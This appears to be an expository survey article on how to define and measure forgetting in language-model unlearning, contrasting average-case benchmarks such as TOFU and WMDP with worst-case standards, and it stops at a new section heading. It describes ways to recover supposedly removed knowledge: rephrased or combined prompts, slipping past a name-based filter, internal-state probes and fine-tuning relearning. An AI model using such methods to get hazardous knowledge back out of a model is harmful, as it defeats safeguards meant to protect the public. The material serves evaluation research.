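# Worst-case and average-case definitions of forgetting in language model unlearning

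## What it means to ask a language model to forget

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds, or no longer reveals, some chosen part of what it learned. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the early work to privacy law, above all the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. A person may ask a company to delete their data after the company has trained a model on it. Researchers have since tried these techniques on copyrighted novels, toxic language and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

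Researchers disagree about how to tell whether unlearning has worked. An average-case standard measures how often the supposedly forgotten information comes back in response to ordinary questions. A worst-case standard measures the most information that any attacker of a stated kind could extract. A model can pass one standard and fail the other.

### Probabilities and draws

A language model, for this purpose, is a very large collection of numbers (its weights) and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn text into probabilities. Given a question, the procedure assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. A program draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

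P(y₁, …, yₘ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, x)

Here x is the question and y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the answer. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) treats the model as a function from a prompt to a probability distribution over answers. There are far too many possible answers to write out the whole distribution, so an evaluator has to sample answers and examine them.

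A language model samples its answers at random, so the same question asked twice can get two different replies. Whether a model reveals a fact is therefore a matter of degree. Scholten and colleagues score each answer with a function h, which ranges from 0 (the answer leaks nothing) to 1 (it leaks everything). If h takes only those two values, the leak probability of a query is the chance that one sampled answer scores 1.

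Many tests avoid the randomness by using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so gives one fixed answer per question. This is convenient but can mislead. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about a news item, which asks what number would replace 666 on a Polish bus route to Hel. Under greedy decoding, three models that had been through unlearning produced irrelevant text. When each model was sampled 64 times at random, at least one of its answers contained the correct number, 669.

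### Forget set, retain set and control

The forget set is the data, or the facts, that the developer wants the model to lose. The retain set is the data or abilities that must survive. A definition needs a retain set because otherwise ruining the model would count as successful unlearning. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark based on 200 fictional authors. GPT-4 wrote a profile of each author as 20 question-and-answer pairs, based on attributes such as birthplace, year of birth and parents' professions. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the profiles. The unlearning task is to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and keep what it learned about the rest. Because the authors are invented, the experimenters know that the model learned about them only from the fine-tuning.

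The third ingredient is the control model, which is trained the same way but never on the forget set. It shows what a model looks like when it never had the information. A control is needed because of how models store information. A company can delete a customer's row from a database, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that there is no way to find and delete one training example inside a model's weights. The nearest equivalent is to leave the example out and train again.

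A single hit in 64 draws does not show that a model always fails. In the bus example, the control, which had trained without the news item, also produced 669 at least once in 64 draws, and 669 is a plausible guess for the successor to 666. Bogen and colleagues similarly note that a model may generate a phone number from what it has learned about other phone numbers, even if that number never appeared in the training data. The control's leak probability is the guess rate. At a guess rate of 0.002, or one answer in 500, a control still has about a 12% chance of at least one hit in 64 draws, so a score of zero is the wrong target. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the overuse of the word "unlearning", note that a blanket refusal to answer can push a leak score towards zero while moving the model away from the control.

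Outside small experiments, the control is often missing. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) calls complete retraining generally infeasible for models of this size, and outside auditors rarely have the training data. Training is also random, so a control is only one of many models that the same procedure could have produced, and a guess rate measured from it has an error bar that is sometimes wide. When *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) rebuilt its controls from independent training draws, the 90th-percentile change in its per-fact measurements was 0.93 nats (units of log-probability), or a factor of about 2.5 in probability. For individual model families, that figure ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats, the latter a factor of about 18.

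### Two goals that share a name

Someone who asks a language model to forget may want to undo the effect of particular training data, or to remove a piece of knowledge or a capability regardless of which data the model learned it from.

Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish the two goals by the control model each requires. Let D be the training data and S the forget set. Undoing the training on S means matching a model trained on D without S. Removing a concept means matching a model trained on D without any of the examples that carry the concept, and S may be only a sample of those. Suppose S holds one biography of a novelist, and an interview elsewhere in D also names the city of her birth. A model trained without the biography still learns the city from the interview. If the unlearned model also names the city, it can still meet the goal of undoing the training on the biography, but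 it fails the goal of removing the city.

They tie this to Feldman's (2020) memorization score for a training example, which is the probability that a model gets the example right after training on it, minus the probability that it gets it right without training on it. If every example in the forget set scores near zero, undoing the training on those examples requires no change to the model, though removing the concept may require a large one.

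Different goals for unlearning also need different tests. A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a given text was in the training data. It can find no trace of the forget set even when the model still knows the subject from other texts, so Triantafillou and colleagues consider it the wrong test for the removal of a dangerous capability. They also cite experiments by Goel and colleagues (2024) on corrupted training data, in which methods designed to undo training failed catastrophically when the forget set held only part of the corrupted data.

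Undoing training is not always the lighter demand. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on mathematical reasoning traces that the developer had no right to use. If those traces taught it to solve hard problems in general, then removing their influence should remove the skill too, unless a control model trained without them also has it. Refusing to reproduce the original questions would not be enough.

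A particular difficulty in removing knowledge is defining where it ends. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model told to forget that Paris is the capital of France may still place the Eiffel Tower in the capital. It is similarly unclear whether forgetting Stephen King covers his biography, books, quotations and film adaptations. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that for some general capabilities there may be no natural subset of the data to leave out, in which case their control cannot be defined.

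Yoon and colleagues and Triantafillou and colleagues both object to using one word for two goals, but they disagree about which goal should keep it. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for undoing the effect of a precisely specified forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues would call that "untraining" and use "unlearning" for removing a concept or behaviour. Privacy requests tend to call for undoing training, and dangerous knowledge for removal everywhere, though these pairings hold only loosely. The two goals coincide when the forget set contains every training example that carries the fact to be forgotten, which is easy to arrange for facts about an invented author. The question of how to measure forgetting can then be considered separately from the choice of goal.

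### How an attacker gets in

A threat model specifies an attacker's goals, knowledge, permitted actions and resources. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Position*, a critique of unlearning benchmarks, that most unlearning papers never give one. For their own tests, they assume the weakest threat model that seems reasonable, in which people ask coherent questions on the topic in the benchmark's language, cannot see the model's internals, and do not use software to search for adversarial phrases.

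Stronger attackers can use other methods, which *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) classifies by the part of the model each method targets.

- Through prompts, an attacker types text and reads the replies.
- Through internal states, an attacker who runs the model on their own machine reads or alters the intermediate numbers that it computes between question and answer.
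- Through the weights, an attacker changes the model itself, for instance by fine-tuning it on a little data so that the lost knowledge returns, which researchers call relearning.

*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, distinguishes unlearning methods that aim to remove information from methods that leave it in the model and restrict the output. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) explains mathematically how the second kind can appear to succeed. It splits a model into a backbone, which builds the internal states, and a decoder, which turns those states into output probabilities. Making the decoder insensitive to a fact can reduce what the outputs reveal almost to zero. But the amount of information about the fact in the internal states depends only on the backbone, and it stays above zero whatever the decoder does. To someone who can only type questions, the model seems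 to have forgotten the fact, but someone who can read the internal states may still recover it.

### Three models and one birth city

Suppose a developer trains a model on the birth city of a fictitious author, like those in TOFU, and then applies two unlearning methods separately, producing models A and B. Model C is a control that never saw the fact. People can ask for the city in 1,000 equally common wordings.

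| Model | Leak probability on 999 wordings | Leak probability on the remaining wording |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| C (control) | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The remaining wording makes up a thousandth of the questions. Nothing else distinguishes it, and the developer does not know which one it is.

A person who asks model A once, in a randomly chosen wording, will almost certainly not learn the city, but one wording elicits it 19 times out of 20. Model B has no such wording, but it gives the city ten times as often as the control however the question is worded. To extract the city, an attacker has to find the right wording for A, or ask B many times and have some way of recognising the true city among the false ones.

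The evidence that A has forgotten is that it does slightly better than the control on 999 questions in 1,000. But no model reaches 0.95 by guessing, so A's weights must still contain the city. The evidence for B is that nobody can reliably get the city out of it with a single question. But its tenfold excess is hard to attribute to the randomness of training, unless the model belongs to one of the noisiest families. This suggests that B has kept something too. If forgetting means behaving exactly like C, neither model has forgotten. It is harder to say which of them is close enough, and we can't tell from the table alone.

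### The form that the definitions share

A definition of forgetting has to fix a way to score a leak, a set of queries (or of attackers), a rule for combining the scores, and a comparison with the control. Write R(M) for the single number that comes out when the rule combines the leak scores of model M over the whole set. Model M counts as having forgotten if

R(M) − R(C) ≤ τ

where C is the control and τ is the tolerance, the excess that one is prepared to put up with. Yoon and colleagues state a more general version, in which the distance between the unlearned model and the control, as random outcomes of training, must not exceed τ. They leave the choice of distance open. It may compare weights, or it may compare behaviour under a stated distribution of prompts.

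The leak score might be the word overlap between the reply and the true answer, a judgement of whether the reply implies that answer, or accuracy on multiple-choice questions. For A, B and C, the score is whether the reply names the city.

The set might hold one exact question, a thousand paraphrases, or every prompt below a certain length. Maini and colleagues worried that, when the set is narrow, a method may change the model's output only for phrasings close to those in the test. If an attacker can access the model's internal states or weights, a list of questions no longer describes the threat, so the set has to contain attackers, each with a limit on queries, computation, data or training steps.

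How A and B compare depends most on the combining rule. Under the mean, A scores (999 × 0.001 + 0.95) / 1,000, or about 0.00195, slightly below the control's 0.002, while B scores 0.02. Under the maximum, A scores 0.95 and B still scores 0.02. The 99th percentile, the level that 99% of wordings do not exceed, again puts A below B, at 0.001, because one wording in 1,000 is too small a share to affect it. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) argues that evaluations should use the worst result over paraphrases of each question because the aim is to find out whether *any* of the information remains in the model.

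The gap between A and the control, C, also depends on whether we compare them before or after averaging over wordings. If we average first, A is only 0.00005 away from C, because A's shortfall on 999 wordings almost exactly cancels its excess on the last one. If we take the absolute gap for each wording and then average, the result is about 0.0019, nearly 40 times as much. That is still well below B's 0.018, but A no longer looks like a copy of the control.

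Even careful authors may make these choices differently. In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that how the target is constructed, which data is retained and how recovery is tested all affect the results that papers report. Published benchmarks mostly measure forgetting by averaging a model's scores on a list of ordinary questions.

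## Forgetting judged by typical queries

The average-case standard starts from a distribution of queries: the questions that people might ask, together with how often they ask each one. Write D(q) for the share of questions that are q, and ℓ(M, q) for the leak probability of model M on q. The expected leak is

Avg(M) = Σ D(q) × ℓ(M, q)

with the sum running over every query. Avg takes the place of R in the general test, so model M counts as having forgotten if Avg(M) − Avg(C) ≤ τ.

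In the birth-city example, this average is 0.0019 for A, about the same as the control's 0.002, and 0.02 for B. If 10,000 people each ask a model once, about 19 will learn the city from A, 200 from B and 20 from the control. Roughly half of A's 19 will have happened to use the one wording on which A fails.

### TOFU's forget quality

Nobody can write down every question about an author, so in practice an evaluator fixes a list, gives each item equal weight and chooses a way to score the answers. In TOFU, the list is the 20 questions about each author in the forget set. Maini and colleagues score each question with a truth ratio:

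truth ratio = (mean of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length) over five wrong answers) ÷ P(right answer | question)^(1/length)

Raising each answer's probability to the power 1/length, where length is the number of tokens, keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers using the same template as the right one. For example, if an author's genre is historical fiction, a wrong answer might say romance. GPT-4 also paraphrased the right answer, because fine-tuning on one exact sentence inflates that sentence's probability. A ratio well below 1 means the model gives the paraphrased right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, and a ratio near 1 means the probabilities are about equal.

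The benchmark then compares the unlearned model with a control. The largest forget set covers 20 authors and gives 400 truth ratios for each model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of ratios. Its p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this p-value the forget quality, so a high value is good. As a check, they compared a model trained on all the authors with one trained without the forget set, and got a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

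"TOFU: A Task of Fictitious Unlearning for LLMs" tested four simple unlearning methods. With only two authors to forget, none reached a forget quality, measured as a p-value, of 0.05, even after ten passes over the data. With more authors, some models reached a high forget quality but became useless, and one answered a question about a writer's future plans by repeating the word "running".

Forget quality belongs with the average-case standards, though it is not literally a mean leak, because every question carries the same small weight. Among 400 questions, one very bad answer moves a curve by at most 1/400. In the birth-city example, the test would fail A if run on the leak probabilities, but only because A leaks slightly less than the control on 999 wordings and the test penalises a consistent difference in either direction. If A matched the control on those 999, the curves would differ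 by a thousandth and A would pass despite its leak on the remaining wording. A pass also means only that the test detected no difference, which is easier to achieve with the 40 questions of the smallest forget set than with 400.

The truth ratio also depends on which sentences are used to compute it. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that forget quality changes significantly depending on whether the original answer or its paraphrase is used. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a model that was asked which language a fictional author writes in. After unlearning, the probability of the original sentence had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and its word overlap with the reply from 1.00 to 0.20, yet the model still replied, "She mainly writes in English." They explain that probabilities must sum to one, so lowering the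 probability of one sentence raises that of others, often its close paraphrases. But English is a good guess for a novelist, and a control might well have given the same answer, so the case is better evidence about the scores than about what the model remembered.

### WMDP's multiple-choice accuracy

The usual test for dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024). It consists of 4,157 four-choice questions that experts wrote on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge adjacent to the hazardous kind, so that publishing them would not help an attacker. The evaluator takes the option the model rates most probable as its answer and reports the percentage correct, where 25% is chance.

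| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, after | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, before | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B, after | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

The "after" rows are for the team's own method, which fine-tunes the model so that hazardous text produces altered internal states. MMLU is a standard multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. By this rough correction for guessing, Zephyr went from knowing 54% of the biosecurity answers to knowing about 6%.

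WMDP has no control model, because Zephyr learned biology in general training and no version of it was trained without the hazardous material. Chance accuracy, 25%, is used instead to estimate how a model without the hazardous knowledge would score. That estimate is probably too low, since someone who knows ordinary biology can often rule out a wrong option. A model that scores exactly 25% may therefore have lost more than the hazardous knowledge.

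Thaker and colleagues report results for RMU, which they describe as the benchmark paper's main baseline. Its overall MMLU score fell only from 58.1 to 57.1, but its virology score fell from 52.4 to 25.9 and its computer security score from 65 to 45. The model lost nearly all the virology knowledge it could demonstrate, and the overall average barely reflected this. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also treats a low WMDP score alone as insufficient evidence of selective forgetting.

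Li, Pan and colleagues also tested the models on 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. The models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the result carries over to other questions in the same format, but little evidence about other formats. Later attacks did recover knowledge from models that had undergone this kind of unlearning.

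### The case for averaging

The mean leak multiplied by the number of people who ask gives the expected number of disclosures. If the harm is that strangers learn someone's birthplace in the ordinary course of using a chatbot, then B, with its 200 disclosures per 10,000 questions, is ten times worse than A. Most people are not attackers and will ask a question once, in plain language. Maini and colleagues chose question answering for TOFU because that is how most people use these systems. A standard based only on the largest leak would rank B well ahead of A, and a developer who followed it would release the model that discloses more personal facts in ordinary use.

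An evaluator can also estimate a mean and its uncertainty. If she draws 1,000 questions at random from D and samples one answer to each, she can expect about 20 leaks from B and 2 from the control. A 95% interval around B's rate would run from roughly 0.012 to 0.031, well above the control's 0.002. The test requires no theory of what an attacker might do, and another laboratory can repeat it.

Repeatable tests let researchers compare unlearning methods. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) is a toolkit that runs 13 unlearning algorithms under 16 metrics on common benchmarks. Such a comparison would be difficult if each result depended on how hard a team had tried to break the model.

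Used properly, the average-case standard does not reward wrecking the model. The forget score alone would. Li, Wang and colleagues show a model that answers a TOFU question by repeating "always" endlessly and gets a perfect zero on all three leak metrics. But the standard also averages scores over the retain set, and TOFU combines its nine retain scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one score is near zero. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08. Comparison with the control also helps detect a wrecked model, since a model that never saw the forget set would still write sentences.

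Failing an average-case test is also strong evidence that a model hasn't forgotten. The average leak rate can't exceed the maximum, so if B leaks the city 2% of the time on average, some wording leaks it at least that often. If ordinary conversation reveals the secret, no attack is needed to extract it.

### Where the queries come from

All of this assumes that the evaluator knows D. Let w be the share of questions that use A's bad wording. A's expected leak is then

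Avg(A) = 0.001 × (1 − w) + 0.95 × w = 0.001 + 0.949w

At w = 0.001, the value in the example, A's expected leak is just below the control's. At w = 0.02, it equals B's. So if 2% of people naturally used the bad wording, the reason for preferring A would disappear, even though the model was the same. The error bars would not show this, because they measure only the sampling error in draws from D and not whether D is the right distribution. Even if D is right and w = 0.001, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 random questions uses the bad wording.

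None of the well-known lists of test questions comes from a record of what people ask deployed models. GPT-4 generated TOFU's questions, and academics and consultants wrote WMDP's. This need not matter if reasonable changes to the questions don't change whether a model is judged to have forgotten. In 2024, Thaker and colleagues tested whether they do, under the weak threat model described earlier.

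One test on TOFU used prompts that joined two questions, one about an author in the forget set and one about an author in the retain set. A model retrained without the forget set answered only the retain-set question correctly, as it should. A model trained to decline questions about the forgotten authors refused the whole prompt. Another method, ECO, uses a classifier to detect forget-set questions and corrupts the prompt when it finds one. Its classifier labeled the combined prompt as a retain-set question, so the model answered both questions correctly. Both methods had appeared to work well when the questions were asked separately.

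One test on WMDP replaced a wrong option in harmless MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the text targeted for unlearning, and left the right answer in place. The change generally raised the original Zephyr model's accuracy, presumably because the new option was easy to reject. After unlearning with RMU, accuracy dropped by 28% across MMLU, to near chance.

The most awkward result comes from a filter that blocks any exchange containing the full name of a forgotten author. The filter leaves the weights alone, so the model still remembers everything, yet it suppressed 99.7% of the answers on the 20-author forget set and left the retain set intact. The one failure was an exchange that contained only the author's last name. The filtered model is a deliberate version of model A, since it is nearly perfect on the listed queries but anyone can get past the filter by leaving out a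 first name. TOFU's forget quality metric would not have certified it, because a fixed refusal differs from the control's output and makes the truth ratio undefined, but a simple count of leaks would have.

ECO's classifier for WMDP had a similar flaw. The testing software began every prompt with a line naming the subject, and many of the harmless subjects had "college" in their names. With that line removed, the classifier was right 37% of the time, worse than a coin toss. This kind of evaluation is common. Of the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 that Thaker and colleagues reviewed, 82% evaluated with a forget set and a retain set of queries, and 31% used TOFU or WMDP.

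An earlier case shows how two equally ordinary lists of questions can give different results for the same model. In 2023 Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to forget Harry Potter, using passages in which generic text replaced the details of the books. They measured the model's Familiarity, a GPT-4 grade of how far its text draws on the Harry Potter world. Its score was 77% below the original model's. Lynch, Guo and colleagues re-tested the model in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), and much of the result held up. The unlearned model still scored below the original on prompts translated into Spanish and Russian, and jailbreak prompts raised its Familiarity only modestly.

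When Lynch and colleagues asked the unlearned model trivia questions, it did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions, and the gap on two-choice questions was small. They suspect that the Familiarity score favored the unlearning method, because a high score requires the vocabulary of the books, which the fine-tuning had taught the model to avoid. In tests that went beyond asking questions, simple classifiers trained on the model's internal states recovered the answers to easy questions as accurately as they did from the original, and fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences from the books brought Familiarity close to the original level. The trivia result is the most damaging to the average-case standard because it requires no attacker. Continuing a passage and answering a quiz question are both typical uses, so whether the model counts as having forgotten depends on how much weight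 each gets.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built BLUR, a benchmark that pairs forget and retain questions for TOFU, Harry Potter, WMDP and RWKU, a set of real celebrities. For each retain question, they measured how much of the original model's answer remained in the unlearned model's answer. With gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set, the Harry Potter score was 0.31 when the question was asked alone and 0.14 when it was paired with a forget-set question. In most cases on Harry Potter and RWKU, pairing cut the score by a factor of two to three.

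Those numbers probably overstate the damage. The benchmark compares each reply with the original model's answer to the retain question alone, but the results don't show how far the original model departs from that answer when it gets two questions at once. Some of the drop may therefore come from answering two questions in one reply. The paired scores also cover only the retained half of each prompt, so they measure lost ability, not leaks.

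The option-swapping test in BLUR has a cleaner baseline, and it changes the ranking of methods. Hu and colleagues replaced a wrong option in MMLU questions with a random keyword from the WMDP forget data. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while gradient ascent rose from 57.8% to 58.5% and SCRUB, which trains a model to diverge from its old answers on the forget set, rose from 59.6% to 60.2%. RMU was ahead of both on the original questions and behind both on the altered ones. Someone choosing a method by its average accuracy would pick differently depending on a change that doesn't affect the right answer.

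### Averages over data points

The same problem arises when averaging over the contents of the forget set. If the birth-city table instead covered 1,000 people who had each asked a company to delete their record, with one question about each person, the mean for A would still be 0.0019, but A would protect 999 people and expose one.

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, argue that membership inference tests of unlearning usually average over data points picked at random. Models memorise a few examples strongly and most weakly, so a random sample consists mainly of examples that were never at much risk. The paper's alternative, RULI, targets the strongly memorised examples. The attacker trains many imitation models, some that learned and then unlearned the example and some that never saw it, and checks which group the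 real model's output resembles more.

When the unlearning method was based on gradient ascent, this attack identified up to 54% of targeted seven-token sequences from a Wikipedia-derived dataset, while wrongly flagging 1% of sequences the model had never seen. Random guessing would identify 1% at that error rate. On two standard image datasets, the attack identified at least 20%. The models were small, and the attacker knew the training and unlearning algorithms and had enough computing power to run them many times. The attack also detects only that a text was in the training data and does not extract it. But people with unusual records often have the most reason to ask for deletion, and averaging over random records gives them almost no weight.

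### Revisions since 2024

Researchers have mostly revised the old benchmarks. *OpenUnlearning* replaces TOFU's reused training questions with paraphrases, adds membership tests, and examines whether the metrics are faithful and robust. It reports 3,668 questions in WMDP, fewer than the 4,157 above, so scores from different papers may be based on different sets of questions. MUSE, a benchmark built on news articles and the Harry Potter books, separates verbatim recall from knowledge of the content and also measures privacy leakage. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) adds questions that require several steps of reasoning and tests whether the knowledge can be recovered.

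The original benchmarks are still widely used. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) evaluates a new method on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. Ren and colleagues consider no single benchmark superior and warn that relying on one may produce models tuned to that benchmark. *K-Bench* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for models deployed as agents, reports that the same three still dominate and criticizes each for counting unlearning as successful once a single output channel stops leaking. For an agent that also calls tools, a distribution of typical questions covers only part of typical use.

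## Forgetting judged by the strongest attacker

Attackers do not draw their questions at random. They look for one that works, and they can try many. The worst-case standard therefore judges a model by its largest leak instead of its mean leak. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, give a version for people who can only type prompts. For every query x and every fact k that the model is meant to lose,

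P(the answer reveals k | x) ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance, and the model's general abilities must stay about the same. If this holds for every query, it holds for the worst one, so for a single fact the condition is Max(M) ≤ ε, with

Max(M) = max over q of ℓ(M, q)

In the birth-city example, Max is 0.95 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.002 for C. With a tolerance of 0.05, B passes and A fails. The average-case standard ranked A and B in the opposite order.

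The maximum does not depend on how often people use each wording, so A's worst case is 0.95 no matter what share of people use the bad one. An evaluator therefore needs to know only which phrasings are possible, not how common they are. The worst case suits harms that need to happen only once. If one person extracts the city and posts it online, it hardly matters that 999 other wordings would have failed.

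The drawback is that the maximum does not reflect how hard the bad wording is to find. Someone who tries A's wordings in random order will need about 500 attempts on average to reach the bad one. If only one wording in a billion were bad, A would still score 0.95.

### What the maximum ranges over

To define a worst case, we have to specify what it is taken over. In the formula above, it is taken over queries, but it can also be taken over facts, sampled answers or attackers. Published tests often take a maximum over some of these and an average over the rest.

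Suppose the developer wants A to forget the birth cities of 1,000 authors, and a different wording reveals each one. An attacker who uses a single wording for everybody has a 0.95 chance of learning one author's city and a 0.001 chance of learning each of the others, so the average is 0.00195. An attacker who finds the best wording for each author averages 0.95. An evaluator could describe either number as the worst-case leak averaged over the forget set. The first is the average leak under the single worst wording, while the second is the average of the leaks under each author's worst wording. Kim and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by requiring the bound to hold for every fact separately.

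A worst-case definition can also maximise over the choice of forget set, taking the one that the method handles least well. A method may erase some data easily and other data hardly at all, so a developer who picks the test data can unintentionally make the method look good. The worst-case forget set may consist of ordinary facts that the model learned in a different way.

When answers are sampled, the worst case depends on how many draws the attacker gets. If one answer leaks with probability p, the chance that at least one of n answers leaks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 64 draws, the number Reisizadeh and colleagues used in the bus example, that chance is 73% for B and 12% for the control. B's leak probability of 0.02 is therefore its worst case only for an attacker who asks once.

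Finally, anyone who has a model's weights can also prompt it, so the strongest attacker with the weights does at least as well as the strongest attacker without them. Access to the weights hardly matters for A, since prompts alone already give 0.95, but it matters a great deal for B. The table doesn't include results for fine-tuning B, which could be anywhere from 0.02 to nearly 1. B's lead over A is therefore established only against attackers who are limited to prompts, and it shrinks as they prompt the model more often.

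### No trace in the weights

The widest class contains everyone who could hold the weights, with unlimited time and computing power. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define forgetting for that case. Let Y be the answer to a question, treated as random, let θ be the trained weights, and let U be the unlearning process. Then U has fully removed the answer if and only if

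I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two are statistically independent.

Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The true answer is 1948. Now imagine a world in which it was 1949, and the same company trains and unlearns the same model there. The weights will differ somewhat between the two worlds, because training is random, but they would also differ between two runs in the same world. Unlearning is complete if the weights are no different *on account of the year*. Nobody could then look at the weights and tell which world they came from, so even the best possible attack would do no better than a coin toss. (One can recast this as a guessing game of the kind cryptographers use.)

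The quantity is also meaningful when it is above zero. If both years are equally likely beforehand, the answer carries one bit of information. An attack that recovers the right year from the weights 95% of the time proves that the weights hold at least 0.71 bits about the answer, and one that is right 75% of the time proves at least 0.19.

The control, C, passes this test even though it names the right city in one answer out of 500. If the author had been born somewhere else, C would have been the same kind of model and would have named the same cities at the same rates. A and B both fail, assuming their extra leaks would have changed to match the true city. So this definition already allows for lucky guesses, unlike the prompt-level definition. It also has no tolerance for small leaks, so a model whose weights favour the true year very slightly fails along with one that recites it.

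Deeb and Roger limit the definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone with a rough sense of history can rule out most dates for the WHO, so a model will always hold some information about when it was founded. They also concede that safety may not require removing information, since making it hard enough to reach may be sufficient. They prefer removal because it is difficult to establish that information is hard enough to reach when nobody can try every jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's restrictions).

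Computing the mutual information directly would mean training many models on data with different answers, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. The obvious attack is relearning, which fine-tunes the model on the forgotten facts, but a model that then answers correctly may have either recovered the facts or learned them afresh. Deeb and Roger therefore use facts that are independent of one another, such as the year Pac-Man came out and the year Juan Carlos became king of Spain. They unlearn all the facts, fine-tune the model on a random subset, and measure accuracy only on the rest. The facts in the subset don't help the model work out the held-back ones, so if accuracy on those rises, they must have been in the weights.

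The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B and four sets of facts: the years of 20th-century events, questions from MMLU, WMDP with overlapping questions removed, and the birthdays of made-up people. The model had learned the first three during its original training and the birthdays through fine-tuning. The attacker got 628 facts, and the test used another 157. The three unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference (which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set), and training on wrong answers.

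| Facts learned in | Unlearning method | Accuracy after the attack, as a share of the original model's |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | All three | At least 88% |
| Fine-tuning (birthdays) | RMU | High |
| Fine-tuning (birthdays) | Gradient difference, wrong answers | Under 35% |

Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the original model in the same way before the comparison, and the figures cover unlearning that lowered retain accuracy by at most 5%. Stronger unlearning did not help much. On the event years, they strengthened RMU until retain accuracy fell to 25%, and the attack still recovered most of the forgotten dates.

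These ratios are not corrected for guessing. With four options, a model that had lost everything would still get about 25% right. If the original model scored 90%, that would give a ratio of 28%, so "under 35%" means that nearly everything was gone, or at least out of this attack's reach. For the same reason, the 88% slightly overstates what the attack recovered. If the original model scored 70%, correcting for guessing would lower it to about 81%.

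Deeb and Roger ran the attack on a model that had never seen any birthdays, and the best accuracy was 31.2%. That is a little above chance, probably because they reported the best of many training settings. A result this close to chance is good evidence that the birthdays were independent of each other. No such control exists for facts from the original training, so the case for their independence rests on how the researchers picked the questions. They were fairly strict, keeping only 785 of the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity.

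At first the attack did recover the birthdays, but that version of the data accidentally gave some people two different ones. A reviewer asked about duplicate names, the researchers fixed the data, and most of the recovery after gradient difference and wrong-answer training disappeared. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that benchmarks like TOFU, which fine-tune a model on invented facts, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be on the knowledge people actually want removed. A worst-case forget set would have to include facts from the original training.

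To check how far a low score on this test can be trusted, Deeb and Roger tried it on a model in which they knew the facts were still there. They taught the birthdays to only the first half of the layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half, while requiring the model to keep other people's birthdays. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack brought it back to 83%. The attack also worked on RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, once they had searched widely enough for a good learning rate.

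But a low score does not prove that the facts were removed. If each fact were hidden in a different place in the model, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. The definition takes a maximum over all attacks, and Deeb and Roger ran one, so their numbers are a lower bound on what the strongest attack would recover. The test also works only for facts that can be made independent. Deeb and Roger see no good way to split an ability like coding into parts so that training on one doesn't improve the others.

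### Four hard cases

The definitions so far differ on several kinds of model and attacker, and these differences help show what a worst-case standard has to specify.

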